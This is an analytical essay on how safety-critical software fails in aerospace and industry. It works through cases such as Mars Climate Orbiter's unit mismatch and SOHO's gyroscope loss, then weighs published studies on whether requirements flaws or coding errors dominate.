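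## How do parts that work separately fail at their interface?

Two teams can each have complete and accurate documents about their own part of a system and still lack a fact that the other team takes for granted. Lutz traced most of the interface faults in her sample to such gaps. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson lists three assumptions engineers make when they examine parts one at a time: each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, the parts do not affect each other through feedback, and the rules for joining them are simple.

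Parts that work separately can fail when combined because they use different units or because one reads the other's clock at the wrong moment. A task can go undone because each of two teams believes the other is doing it. An action can have a side effect that disables something another part needs. Two parts may also exchange data in a valid format but interpret it differently. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer screening in England, where some women received invitations only until their 70th birthday instead of their 71st. The final report on the incident blamed a mismatch between how the national specifications expressed age and how the computer system defined it.

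### Mars Climate Orbiter: the wrong units

Mars Climate Orbiter launched on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while a team at JPL in California handled navigation. On 23 September 1999 the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit around Mars. Controllers lost its signal as it passed behind the planet, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never regained it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a data file that one team passed to the other.

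The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft one way by spinning the other. Sunlight pressing on the orbiter's single solar array, which stuck out to one side, gradually built up momentum in the wheels. Thrusters had to fire from time to time to remove this momentum, and each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground called SM_FORCES, for "small forces", calculated the thrusters' effect from data the spacecraft sent back. It wrote the results to a file, which JPL's navigators used to work out the trajectory.

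The file recorded impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software treated each impulse as less than a quarter of its true size. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so an impulse of one pound-force second changed its velocity by about 7 millimetres a second, but the navigation software would have calculated a change of 1.6. Errors this small matter on a long journey because a spacecraft whose velocity is off by one millimetre a second drifts almost nine kilometres in 100 days if nothing corrects it.

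The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The original plan was to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day to cancel out the effects of sunlight. Systems engineers later decided the flip was unnecessary and dropped it, but nobody told the navigators. They were expecting a spacecraft much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier orbiter with symmetrical solar arrays. This second mismatch between the same two groups multiplied the effect of the first.

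The navigators had signs of trouble for months. At first they could not use the files, because of format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Lockheed Martin emailed them about each thruster firing, and they estimated the effects themselves. Within a week of starting to use the corrected files in April 1999, they could see that the files understated the thrusters' effect. But they tracked the spacecraft partly by its Doppler shift, a change in radio frequency that shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that direction.

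The spacecraft itself calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA thought an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the error. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had not taken part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software. They raised their concerns informally and by email, and did not properly use the project's formal system for reporting problems.

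The last course correction, on 15 September, was meant to set the orbiter's closest approach to Mars at 226 kilometres. Over the next week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before the engine fired it fell to 110. The team discussed another correction, but nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures for one. The orbiter could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres, but when engineers repeated the calculation with the correct units after the loss, they got 57 kilometres.

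### How the conversion disappeared

The board identified the root cause as the failure to use metric units in the ground program. In 2001, Edward Euler and two colleagues from the Lockheed Martin side of the project traced the error further back. The program came from Mars Global Surveyor, and its thruster equation included the conversion from pounds to newtons, but nothing in the code drew attention to it. Mars Climate Orbiter had different thrusters, so programmers replaced the equation. This removed the conversion, and nobody noticed because nobody knew it had been there.

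An acceptance test then compared the program's output with a reference answer that contained the same error, so the program passed. Agreement between two calculations is weak evidence that they are correct if both depend on the same mistaken assumption. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup unit offered no protection against an error it shared with the active one.

The official account of the testing is different. NASA found that the developers had not properly used the interface specification in building or testing the program, and that they had apparently not done end-to-end testing, which follows data from its source to its final use. Easterbrook (2005), in *Bugs in the Space Program*, adds that the project considered ground software less critical. Both accounts can be true, since a program can be tested and pass without anyone using the specification, but they suggest different lessons. The board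 recommended an audit of all data exchanged between the two teams and found that the programmers had needed more training in following the specification. The developers' account suggests that a conscientious programmer could have read the specification and still believed that the inherited program met it.

Lockheed Martin's engineers had an interest in showing that the mistake was understandable, but NASA did not put all the blame on them. In a statement a week after the loss, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of its own systems engineering and checks to detect it.

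"Root cause" also means something different here than in Lutz's study, which looked for the human misunderstanding behind an error. NASA's rules defined it as the first action or omission in the chain of events that better procedures, or better adherence to them, could have controlled. Leveson objects that investigators have no sound basis for choosing one event in a chain as the root cause, and that they tend to pick one that is familiar, departs from a standard or is politically acceptable. The wrong units were familiar and departed from a standard. Dropping the daily flip also contributed, but it is harder to describe as a mistake.

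The two Mars probe teams had a correct written agreement on units, although news reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, which described one team working in metric units and the other in English ones, could give the impression that they had none. The ground program therefore contained a coding error as well as an interface flaw. A local check could have found the error, but a number in a file is not labeled with its unit, so the checker would have needed a correct figure for the thrusters' impulse in newton-seconds. The actual check used a wrong reference answer, and nobody was responsible for confirming that the inherited program still produced newton-seconds after the equation changed.

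### Titan IV and Milstar: a constant without an owner

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage launched a Milstar military communications satellite. The satellite was bound for geosynchronous orbit, where it would circle the Earth once a day. A software engineer made the first error while entering constants for the Centaur's navigation unit, typing −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

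The constant belonged to a filter that smoothed measurements of the roll rate, the speed at which the vehicle turned about its long axis. With the wrong constant, the filter reduced the measured roll rate to zero. The Centaur lost control of its roll and then of its other two axes, and its small thrusters fired until they ran out of fuel. The satellite ended up in a useless low elliptical orbit.

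The typing mistake survived until launch because the process of producing and checking the constants crossed the boundary between two suppliers. Lockheed Martin supplied the flight control software, and Honeywell supplied the inertial measurement software. Leveson reports that several people carried out parts of the process, but each fully understood only their own part. There was no formally documented procedure for creating or updating the database of constants, and the accident investigators could not identify anyone responsible for the whole process.

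A separate contractor carried out independent verification, but it tested the software with default values for the constants instead of the actual flight values. The software passed because it worked correctly with the defaults. Nobody was responsible for comparing the final constants with the intended ones, and everyone could assume that someone else had done it. The comparison only required checking one number against the original, not simulating the whole rocket. Easterbrook's lesson from Ariane 5, "test what you fly", also applies here, to data as well as code.

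The mistake could also have been found at the launch site. A vehicle standing on the pad turns with the Earth, so its instruments should register a small rotation, but the software consistently reported a roll rate of zero. According to Leveson, nobody was responsible for monitoring this reading or for checking that the filters worked. Engineers had noticed problems after the software arrived at the site and reported them to Lockheed Martin in Denver, where nobody seems to have taken them seriously.

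The programme had also cut the number of people who might have followed up. The Titan programme office had no permanent government staff working on the Centaur's software, because it considered the software mature and stable. Since 1994 it had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. Hardware was usually checked right up to launch, but people may have assumed that testing had already removed every software error.

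Designers included the filter early in the work on the first Milstar satellite. The manufacturer later found that the satellite did not need it, but the programme kept it for "consistency", much as the Ariane programme kept its alignment function so that two rockets would have software in common. In both cases, the unneeded function destroyed or crippled the mission.

Leveson studied this loss alongside Ariane 5, the two Mars missions and the SOHO solar observatory. She concluded that in most cases the components had operated according to their specifications and that their combined behaviour caused the disaster. That describes Ariane 5 well but fits Mars Climate Orbiter and the Titan poorly, because the orbiter's ground program violated its interface specification and the Titan's filter constant was wrong. She also found that partners in different places shared responsibility, with gaps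 between them, and that nobody completely understood what all the groups were doing, which fits all five losses better.

### SOHO: a gyroscope switched off

NASA and the European Space Agency jointly operated SOHO, the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory. By the summer of 1998, it had completed its planned two-year mission and begun an extended one. The flight operations team had revised the procedures for commanding the spacecraft to cut costs, reduce interruptions to observations and limit wear on the gyroscopes. Controllers lost contact with SOHO on 25 June 1998, after a routine calibration of its three roll gyroscopes.

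To reduce wear, the revised procedure switched off one gyroscope after calibration. But SOHO needed this gyroscope in its emergency mode, in which it used thrusters to turn back towards the Sun after losing its orientation. The spacecraft could restart the gyroscope automatically only if the procedure had enabled that function, and the revised version omitted the command to do so. Information about the gyroscope had circulated by email but was never included in the revised procedure. Controllers may use a procedure long after the recipients of an email have moved on or forgotten it.

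Another mistake in the procedure left a second gyroscope on its sensitive setting, so its readings were 20 times too high. These readings triggered the emergency mode, which then relied on the gyroscope that was switched off. The controllers saw that the two gyroscopes disagreed, wrongly concluded that the working one had failed, and turned it off. SOHO spun away from the Sun and lost power. Restoring communication took four months.

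The command to switch off the gyroscope reduced wear, as intended, but it also affected the emergency mode, which needed the gyroscope. A reviewer who checked the command only against its purpose would have approved it. To see the danger, the reviewer would have needed to ask which other functions used the gyroscope. The revised procedure relied on the gyroscope running whenever an emergency required it, but no one was responsible for making sure it was.

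SOHO's procedures were not checked thoroughly, so their failure can't be attributed only to how they combined. Leveson reports that the team changed what a procedure did without properly documenting or reviewing the change, and bypassed formal reviews of critical decisions. Three months before the loss, problems with the ground software had triggered the emergency mode, and a shortcut during the recovery had triggered it a second time. Someone had recommended a comprehensive review of the software and procedures, but the organisations gave other work priority.

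Oversight of SOHO had also weakened since launch. NASA had once assigned a dedicated person to direct the operations team and deal with ESA, but by 1998 one employee spent less than a tenth of his time following the spacecraft. ESA was responsible for its technical integrity and safety but had enough staff only for routine situations. This left few people to consult about how a change would affect the emergency mode.

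### Starliner: a clock and a set of thrusters

Boeing built its Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It first flew to orbit on 20 December 2019, without a crew, and was meant to dock automatically and stay for about a week.

The capsule set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket, which another company, United Launch Alliance, had built. It read the time too early, before the rocket had set its clock for the final countdown, so the capsule's clock was 11 hours off. Both clocks worked, but the capsule's software depended on an assumption about when the rocket's time would be valid.

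After separating from the rocket, Starliner was supposed to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit. Its software timed its actions by the clock, so it missed this manoeuvre and fired small thrusters to hold a precise orientation that the capsule did not yet need. Communication problems delayed the controllers' attempts to intervene. By the time they had put the capsule into a stable orbit, it had used too much propellant to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

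Because of the clock problem, engineers looked for other errors during the flight and found one in the thruster mapping, the table that determines which thruster responds to which command. Before re-entry, the capsule separates from its service module, which then fires thrusters to move away. The mapping for this manoeuvre was wrong, so the module could have hit the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

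Boeing had tested the mission in segments, which the team thought more sensible than a complete run from launch to docking lasting more than 25 hours. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, told reporters in February 2020 that a joint test with United Launch Alliance had stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. The two vehicles passed, but the capsule's clock error had no visible effect until after separation. If the test had continued until the capsule was due to enter orbit, it would have shown the capsule missing the manoeuvre.

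That longer run would not have exposed the thruster error, because the service module separates at the end of the mission. Finding the error required a test from undocking to landing with the real propulsion controller or an accurate copy. The disposal manoeuvre passed when Boeing tested it with a software stand-in for the controller, but nobody had made sure that the stand-in used the same mapping as the flight hardware.

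## What did later studies of accidents and anomalies find?

Cases such as Starliner and Mars Polar Lander show how a flaw can cause a loss, but not how often each kind of flaw does. Since Lutz studied Voyager and Galileo, researchers have sorted accidents, problems in flight and records of software changes by cause. Missing or wrong requirements are common in all of these studies, but it is less clear whether they are more common than coding errors. In the largest set of records, from a NASA mission with millions of lines of code, coding errors account for almost half of the safety-critical failures.

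### Accidents and close calls

Leveson studied the losses of Ariane 5, the two Mars probes, the Titan's satellite and SOHO mainly through the official investigation reports. She looked for systemic factors, the reasons people made a technical error or failed to notice it. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, the technical cause was a flawed seal, and the systemic factors included poor problem reporting and an ineffective safety programme. In several of the reports, investigators blamed software without examining how it was developed, so she used other sources where she could find them.

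Leveson saw complacency in all five cases and thought it lay behind most of the other factors. For instance, JPL had navigated between planets successfully for 30 years, and the Mars Climate Orbiter investigators described a widespread belief that "orbiting Mars is routine". Some checks were also superficial. Lockheed Martin's software quality staff confirmed that the form approving the Titan's constants had all its signatures, but left checking the constants to the engineers who had produced them.

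In four of the five cases, people reported problems by email or voicemail instead of through the formal system; the Ariane report does not discuss the subject. Before the Titan launch, an engineer at the launch site noticed the wrong roll rates. She left a voicemail for Lockheed Martin in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. In Denver, the engineer who had specified the filter's values listened to the voicemail with his own supervisor, and they phoned her supervisor, who had just returned. He could not find the email and promised to call back. By the time he did, the engineer who understood the filter had left the room, and nobody in Denver ever spoke to the engineer who had seen the readings.

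Four cases also involved software that the mission did not need, or that ran when it was not needed. Leveson points to Ariane's alignment function, the Titan's filter, the early sensor readings on Mars Polar Lander, and a new function in SOHO's command procedures, which the team added for a manoeuvre that the existing software could already perform.

Leveson concluded that in every case except perhaps the Titan, the software did what its requirements and design called for, but the requirements were wrong. Mars Climate Orbiter doesn't clearly fit this conclusion, because its ground program violated the interface specification. However, Leveson cites James Oberg's claim in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that JPL never specified the units.

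She also suggests that specifications leave out so much because standards and industry practice often forbid "negative" requirements, which state what the software must not do. Engineers therefore tend to describe normal operation well and abnormal conditions poorly, although most safety requirements are easiest to express as prohibitions, such as "Do not shut down the engines before touchdown."

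Five cases are too few to support a percentage, and Leveson chose them because software was involved. She also didn't compare them with successful missions, which may have had the same informal emails and unneeded functions. Her study is therefore better evidence of how such losses happen than of how much each factor raises the risk.

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looked at a wider range of industries in its booklet *Out of control*. The booklet covers failures of control systems, the equipment that starts, stops and regulates machinery. The second edition (2003) kept the 1995 edition's analysis of incidents unchanged, so its figures describe events from more than 30 years ago. The incidents included fatal crushing, amputations, gas releases and a drilling rig that began to list.

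According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade news report, HSE's booklet describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises 22 more. HSE gave each incident one primary cause. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, and changes made after commissioning caused 20%. Design and implementation caused 15%, operation and maintenance another 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%. These percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 of the 34 incidents.

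Specification problems were therefore three times as common as design and implementation problems. But that ratio is based on 20 incidents, and some of the seven incidents that followed later changes may also have involved a wrong requirement or a coding error. Control systems also contain relays, valves and sensors, so these are not purely software failures. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness and chose cases that straightforward precautions could have prevented, so the sample is not necessarily typical.

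Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, assembled a larger collection. Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books and journals for incidents in which software behaved unexpectedly and different software might have changed the outcome. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) analysed 47 of them. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* extended the collection to 55, dating from 1962 to 2023. Thirty-one involved spacecraft, and the rest involved aircraft, rockets, missiles, medical devices and commercial services. Twelve of the 55 were close calls with no loss of life or mission.

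Prokop asked the same questions about each of the 55 incidents. She judged that additional code could have prevented 22 of them, or 40%. This category, which she calls "absence of code", includes missing requirements, unexpected inputs and physical effects that engineers had not fully understood. Her table lists ten incidents, or 18%, that resulted from poor programming or a classic computer science problem, such as two processes interfering with each other's timing, although the paper's abstract puts the figure at 16%.

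One incident, a 2020 outage of Amazon's cloud services, is in both categories. That leaves 24 incidents, or 44%, in neither. Their causes include mistaken commands, wrong data and existing code that did the wrong thing. Mars Climate Orbiter and Starliner's first flight are in this group even though each involved a mismatch between two parts of a system, so the 40% figure leaves out some interface flaws.

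Prokop hesitates to equate absent code with a missing requirement. In 2007, a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Someone could have written a requirement that the software's calculations allow for the date line, but she doubts that engineers write requirements in such detail in practice. She asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

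Answers to such questions also depend heavily on judgement. Prokop answered "no" for Ariane 5, although a few more lines of code would have saved the rocket, and classified it as poor programming instead. She also judged that nine incidents arose from "unknown-unknowns", dangers that a project could not reasonably have discovered in advance. She counted the two 737 MAX crashes as one of the nine, even though a Boeing test pilot had responded slowly to MCAS in a simulator.

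The number of incidents involving absent code also rose, from about 14 of 47 (30%) in the 2023 report to 22 of 55 later. Since the collection grew by only eight incidents, either all eight involved absent code or Prokop reclassified some earlier ones.

Prokop's clearest result is that the software produced wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents and stopped or fell silent in only eight. She judged that restarting the software would have helped in four cases. Leveson also reports that in almost all the software-related accidents she knows of, the software did something wrong rather than ceasing to work. Engineers can detect a silent computer with a simple timer, but to detect wrong output they need some independent idea of what the right output would be.

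### Problems in flight

Accident collections leave out the many problems that controllers fix before a loss occurs. Lutz and Mikulski studied these problems in JPL's anomaly records. An anomaly is any behaviour that differs from what an operator expected, whether or not anything is broken. The operator describes what happened in a report, an analyst investigates, and the report stays open until someone records the corrective action.

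They took 189 reports that the projects had rated as most critical, from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Galileo, which was also in Lutz's original study, was one of the seven, as were Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander. In 145 cases the response was a change to something other than the flight software, such as procedures, documents or software on the ground. The other 44 led to changes to the flight software:

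- 15 needed changes only to the code.
- 11 led to new requirements.
- 9 needed changes to the design but not to the requirements.
- 9 did not fit these groups. They included two faulty earlier patches, a prepared emergency command, a fix that the project decided not to make, and five reports with too little information to classify.

Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that hardly any of the 11 new requirements corrected an earlier one. Usually, the existing requirements were correct but none covered the situation that arose. The two could have expected to find more wrong requirements after launch, because most of the critical anomalies found during testing in Lutz's earlier work had involved requirements or interfaces.

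Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, software requested data just as the data became unavailable, and several components lost synchronisation. In another, both redundant units failed, and messages piled up until they overflowed the queue and the computer restarted. Drifting debris temporarily prevented one spacecraft from working out its position.

The other four made up for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits. After one spacecraft's solar panel was damaged and could not open as planned, engineers added a new capability to the software. On another, an antenna disturbed nearby measuring devices, and their false readings caused components to reset unnecessarily. Engineers could not reach the hardware, so they changed the software to tolerate the noise.

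It is debatable whether all 11 show flaws in the original requirements. In Jackson and Zave's terms, a broken solar panel makes false a domain assumption that may have been true at launch. The original requirements could have told the software how to handle the breakage, but no project can prepare for every possible failure. Lutz and Mikulski called their results "somewhat negative" because they could not see how a better requirements process would readily have prevented these changes. They did recommend more analysis of hazards and failure scenarios, since even a plan that engineers decide not to implement can help them respond later.

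Lutz and Mikulski also took the small number of requirements problems as a sign that testing had removed most of them. Engineers might instead have been masking flaws in the flight software by changing ground procedures, which are easier to alter. Lutz and Mikulski checked the other 145 reports and found only six that involved a flight software problem. Engineers would not have changed the flight software's requirements had they foreseen any of these six problems.

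*Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, by Lutz and Mikulski, casts some doubt on the idea that testing had removed most requirements problems. It compares the 189 reports with 326 from prelaunch tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Of the anomalies that led to changes in flight software, 35 of 160 (22%) in testing and 11 of 44 (25%) after launch involved missing or incomplete requirements. The samples differ, since the test reports covered every level of severity and came from different spacecraft, but they show no drop in the share of missing requirements after launch.

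This comparison also included cases in which people misunderstood software that was working correctly. One tester expected a component that was switched off to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted, as its requirements specified. On another spacecraft, the command to "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover. The researchers counted such confusion, along with new requirements, as "requirements discovery". By this broader measure, requirements were involved in 65 of the 326 test anomalies (20%) and 25 of the 189 critical anomalies in flight (13%).

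When the software's behaviour confused testers, the project usually changed nothing, because the software had behaved correctly. Lutz and Mikulski warn that flight controllers might later make the same mistake, with more serious results. They therefore recommend documenting behaviour that surprises people, even if it is correct.

Lutz and Mikulski's *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* later examined a slightly larger set of 199 critical anomalies from the same seven spacecraft. The most common response, in 31% of cases, was a change to procedures or documents. Ground software was changed in 23% of cases and flight software in 22%. Only 18% of the anomalies occurred during critical phases such as launch, entry into orbit or landing. Hardware failures, recoveries from earlier faults and special procedures such as calibrating an instrument triggered about a third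 of the anomalies. Problems with obtaining or delivering data triggered another 35%, which the researchers had not expected for critical anomalies.

Both researchers classified every report separately and then discussed their differences, which makes the sorting more reliable than one person's judgement. But they sorted the reports mainly by what triggered the anomaly and what people changed afterwards, which may not reveal the original mistake. For example, the 15 changes to code alone included adjustments to a time limit and filter settings. Unlike Lutz's root causes, a count of fixes does not show whether a programmer mistyped such a value or an engineer based it on a false assumption.

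### A mission with more coding faults

The strongest evidence against the dominance of requirements flaws comes from Maggie Hamill and Katerina Goseva-Popstojanova. In *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* (2009), they analysed two large projects and found that the most common types of fault were requirements faults, coding faults and data problems, and that a single failure often resulted from several faults in different parts of the system.

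Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* gives more detail on one of its cases, a large, unnamed, safety-critical NASA mission. The mission's software had 21 large components and more than 8,000 files. Over ten years, the project recorded about 2,500 change requests because the software failed, or could have failed, to meet a requirement. About half came from analysis, such as reviewing documents and code, and 38% from testing. Only 3% came from problems in orbit.

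Requirements faults, coding faults and data problems caused 82% to 86% of the change requests in each release of the software. Coding faults were especially common among the most serious failures, causing almost half of the safety-critical failures (less than 9% of the total) and 53% of the failures in orbit. About 75 failures occurred in orbit (3% of 2,500), so coding faults caused roughly 40 of them.

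The project's own analysts chose the fault types from a fixed list, and the researchers then grouped them into broader categories. *Exploring the missing link* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2012) explains how failures were classified when one mistake led to another. If a missing requirement led to a coding error that caused a failure during integration testing, the failure counted as a requirements fault. This rule should have raised the number of requirements faults, so it cannot explain why coding faults were so common. But it applied only if the analyst recognised that a requirement was missing. An analyst who saw a wrong line of code and looked no further would have recorded a coding fault.

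The 2012 paper also suggests why requirements faults were less prominent in orbit. It covers 1,257 change requests with completed corrections. Requirements faults caused about a third of them, and in 59% of those cases engineers changed only the requirements documents. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova infer that these faults were usually caught before anyone wrote the corresponding code. Such faults would add to the overall count without reaching a spacecraft. Coding faults can arise only once there is code, so there are fewer stages at which to catch them.

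The corrections also show that faults can cross component boundaries. In 15% of cases, engineers had to change the failed component and at least one other. In another 3%, they changed only other components. Project staff explained that components shared data and that changing a different component was sometimes the quickest fix. So one component's failure can expose a fault in another, as happened on Ariane 5.

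### The results compared

The table sets these results beside those of Lutz's original study.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | When people found the flaw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz's Voyager and Galileo study | 387 software errors, 209 of them safety-related | Program faults, root causes and process flaws | Integration and system testing | Safety-related errors came mostly from requirements and interface misunderstandings |
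| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | One primary cause per incident | After the incident | 44% specification, 15% design and implementation |
| Leveson | 5 spacecraft losses | Technical and organisational factors | After the loss | Wrong requirements in all but perhaps one |
| Lutz and Mikulski, critical anomalies | 189 reports from seven spacecraft | What people changed in response | After launch | Of 44 flight software changes, 15 code only, 11 new requirements, 9 design |
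| Lutz and Mikulski, rover tests | 326 reports from two rovers | New or misunderstood requirements | Integration and system testing | 20% involved requirements |
| Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill | About 2,500 change requests from one mission | The fault type chosen by project analysts | Mostly before use, 3% in orbit | Coding faults caused almost half of safety-critical failures |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | Yes-or-no judgements about each incident | After the incident or close call | 40% absent code, 18% poor programming |

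Requirements problems are substantial in every row, even the one that least supports the claim that they dominate. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill list requirements faults as one of the three main types on the mission they studied. A quarter of the flight software changes that Lutz and Mikulski studied led to new requirements. None of these results supports blaming dangerous software errors mainly on careless programming.

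In the NASA records from after launch, changes to code alone were the largest group among the flight software changes that Lutz and Mikulski studied, and coding faults caused most of the failures in orbit on the mission that Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill studied. These results are only partly comparable, because one is a count of corrections and the other is a count of causes, but neither supports the claim that requirements flaws cause most software problems in flight.

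The findings conflict most sharply on which errors are dangerous. Lutz found that inadequate requirements caused a larger share of safety-related errors than of other errors. On the mission that Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill studied, coding faults caused more of the safety-critical failures than any other type of fault did. Both datasets come from NASA projects and consist mostly or entirely of problems found before the software was in use, so the difference between testing and flight cannot by itself explain the conflict.

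Results also differ across studies of ordinary commercial software. Lutz and Mikulski cite Lauesen and Vinter's examination of 200 defect reports from the first months after a product's release, which found that missing requirements were the most frequent cause. They contrast this with work by Leszak and colleagues, in which implementation defects took up 75% of the effort. The first result is about frequency and the second is about effort, and a missing requirement can be common but take little effort to correct.

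Analysts can draw different conclusions even from the same accident. Leveson attributed four of the five losses she examined to wrong requirements, with the Titan as a possible exception. All five are also in Prokop's collection. Prokop classified Mars Polar Lander and SOHO as absent code, which is compatible with Leveson's view, and agreed that the Titan was different. But she attributed Ariane 5 to poor programming and Mars Climate Orbiter to wrong data. An analyst could therefore blame requirements for 80% of these losses by Leveson's judgement, but 40% by Prokop's.

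Another difficulty is how to classify interface faults. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill compared their results with three other studies, including Lutz and Mikulski's, and concluded that coding, interface and integration faults together roughly equal or outnumber requirements and design faults. This grouping separates late development mistakes from early ones. Because it counts interface faults with coding faults, it does not test whether requirements and interface flaws together outnumber coding errors. Counting interface faults with requirements and design faults instead could reverse the result for all failures taken together. It would make less difference for the safety-critical failures, almost half of which came from coding faults alone.

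## How far do the data support calling these flaws the dominant cause?

In 1998 Ladkin wrote that a requirements error behind the loss of Ariane 5 was no surprise, since "over 90% of safety-critical systems failures are requirements errors". He attributed the figure to a JPL study "that has become folklore", mentioned Knight and Leveson as another source, and ended with "I believe". The whole remark is in parentheses, and his references do not include a JPL study.

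Most measured shares are much lower than 90%. HSE's figure was 44%, and Prokop's for absent code was 40%. Leveson's four losses out of five come closest, but the sample is very small. Lutz's work on Voyager and Galileo is the obvious candidate for the JPL study, but she counted errors found in testing, not failures in use, and missing requirements played a part in nearly half of one large group of safety-related errors. If Ladkin meant the best-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, it could not be the source of the 90% figure either, because the programmers all worked from one specification and the experiment tested whether their programs would fail independently.

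In *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018) cite a similar figure for a different cause. It comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that human-computer interaction caused 92% of computer-related incidents. They take this as a sign of a gap between specifications and what people can do, and so use a figure about operators to support a claim about specifications.

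### A missing requirement for every accident

In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* (2006), Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center challenged the habit of blaming requirements. They accepted that poor requirements contribute to many failures, but gave "90% of all accidents are due to requirements failure" as an example of a sweeping generalisation.

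Critics' main objection is that, in hindsight, an analyst can always write a requirement that would have prevented an accident. The analyst can then argue that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so they must have missed the requirement. This reasoning works equally well for every accident, so it cannot separate accidents caused by requirements flaws from other accidents. For example, someone misplaced a decimal point when typing a constant for the Titan's filter. An analyst could say that the project lacked a requirement to compare the final constants with the originals. Such a requirement might well have saved the satellite, but this description reclassifies a typing error as a requirements flaw.

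Johnson and Holloway add that requirements work comes early in a project, so people who trace an error backwards may mistake the earliest stage for the deepest cause. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, preferred to look for root causes in management and quality control. On this view, no project can identify every requirement, so it matters more whether it has ways to catch the ones it missed. Researchers also have an interest in claiming that their own technique would have prevented a famous accident.

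Hindsight affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Prokop acknowledges that it is much easier after a mishap to know what code to add. The errors Lutz studied are less exposed to this problem because engineers found them before any accident.

### The same faults under different headings

The choice of categories can also change the result. Johnson and Holloway compare two collections of bug reports. Otto Vinter analysed more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded real-time projects and classified 24% of them as requirements problems. Boris Beizer, whose earlier work Vinter built on, had studied more than 16,000 reports from software projects funded by the US government and classified only 8% as requirements problems.

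Johnson and Holloway doubt that government projects were so much better at requirements. They attribute the difference to the classification schemes, since Vinter used nine main categories and Beizer used several dozen. That is plausible, but they did not test it by sorting one set of reports under both schemes, and the projects themselves may have differed.

The share of Vinter's reports attributed to requirements depends heavily on what counts as a requirements flaw. Of the reports he put under requirements, 48% involved misunderstandings, 27% involved requirements that had changed, and 19% involved missing constraints. Counting only the missing constraints would attribute about 5% of all the reports to requirements. Adding the 25% of reports that concerned functionality to his requirements category, on the grounds that the software did the wrong thing, would raise its share from 24% to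 49%.

For *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) surveyed AT&T developers about one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. Requirements problems accounted for 4.9% of the problem reports, design for 10.6% and coding for 18.2%. Most of the remaining reports concerned the tests themselves, repeated an earlier report or described something that was not a fault.

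Perry and Stieg then asked about the design and coding faults in more detail. They classified 49% of these as interface faults, meaning faults that involved something a module used but that was outside the module. Two earlier studies of other systems had found 39% and 68%.

These figures support opposite conclusions about which faults dominate. Among requirements, design and coding faults, coding accounts for 54%. But requirements and interface faults together make up about 56% of the same total. Both shares can exceed half because many interface faults were also coding faults. The 56% is a rough estimate, and it relies on Perry and Stieg's broad definition of an interface fault, which includes faulty error handling as well as mismatches between two parts' assumptions.

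Even the figures quoted from HSE's booklet vary. Johnson and Holloway give 40% for requirements, not 44%, and 11% for software bugs, a category the trade report does not list.

### An engine failure with several causes

Johnson and Holloway examined an incident on 4 October 2002 to show what a single label can hide. After a Boeing 717 took off from Launceston, Australia, the fuel flow to its right engine dropped to zero without warning. The crew landed safely on the other engine.

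Each engine had an electronic controller with two redundant channels. When both channels of the right engine's controller failed, it cut the power to a fuel valve, and a spring closed the valve. The two channels had failed for different reasons:

- **Channel A** had a memory problem. The designers had filled unused memory with binary 1s, and some of these had changed to 0s. This caused a checksum, a number used to detect changes in stored data, to come out wrong.
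- **Channel B** had cracked solder joints at five resistors, probably because the resistors and the circuit board expanded by different amounts when they warmed up.

Both channels used the same type of resistor package, so the cracking could affect either one. Intermittent faults did not always trigger a maintenance warning, which made the deterioration hard to notice.

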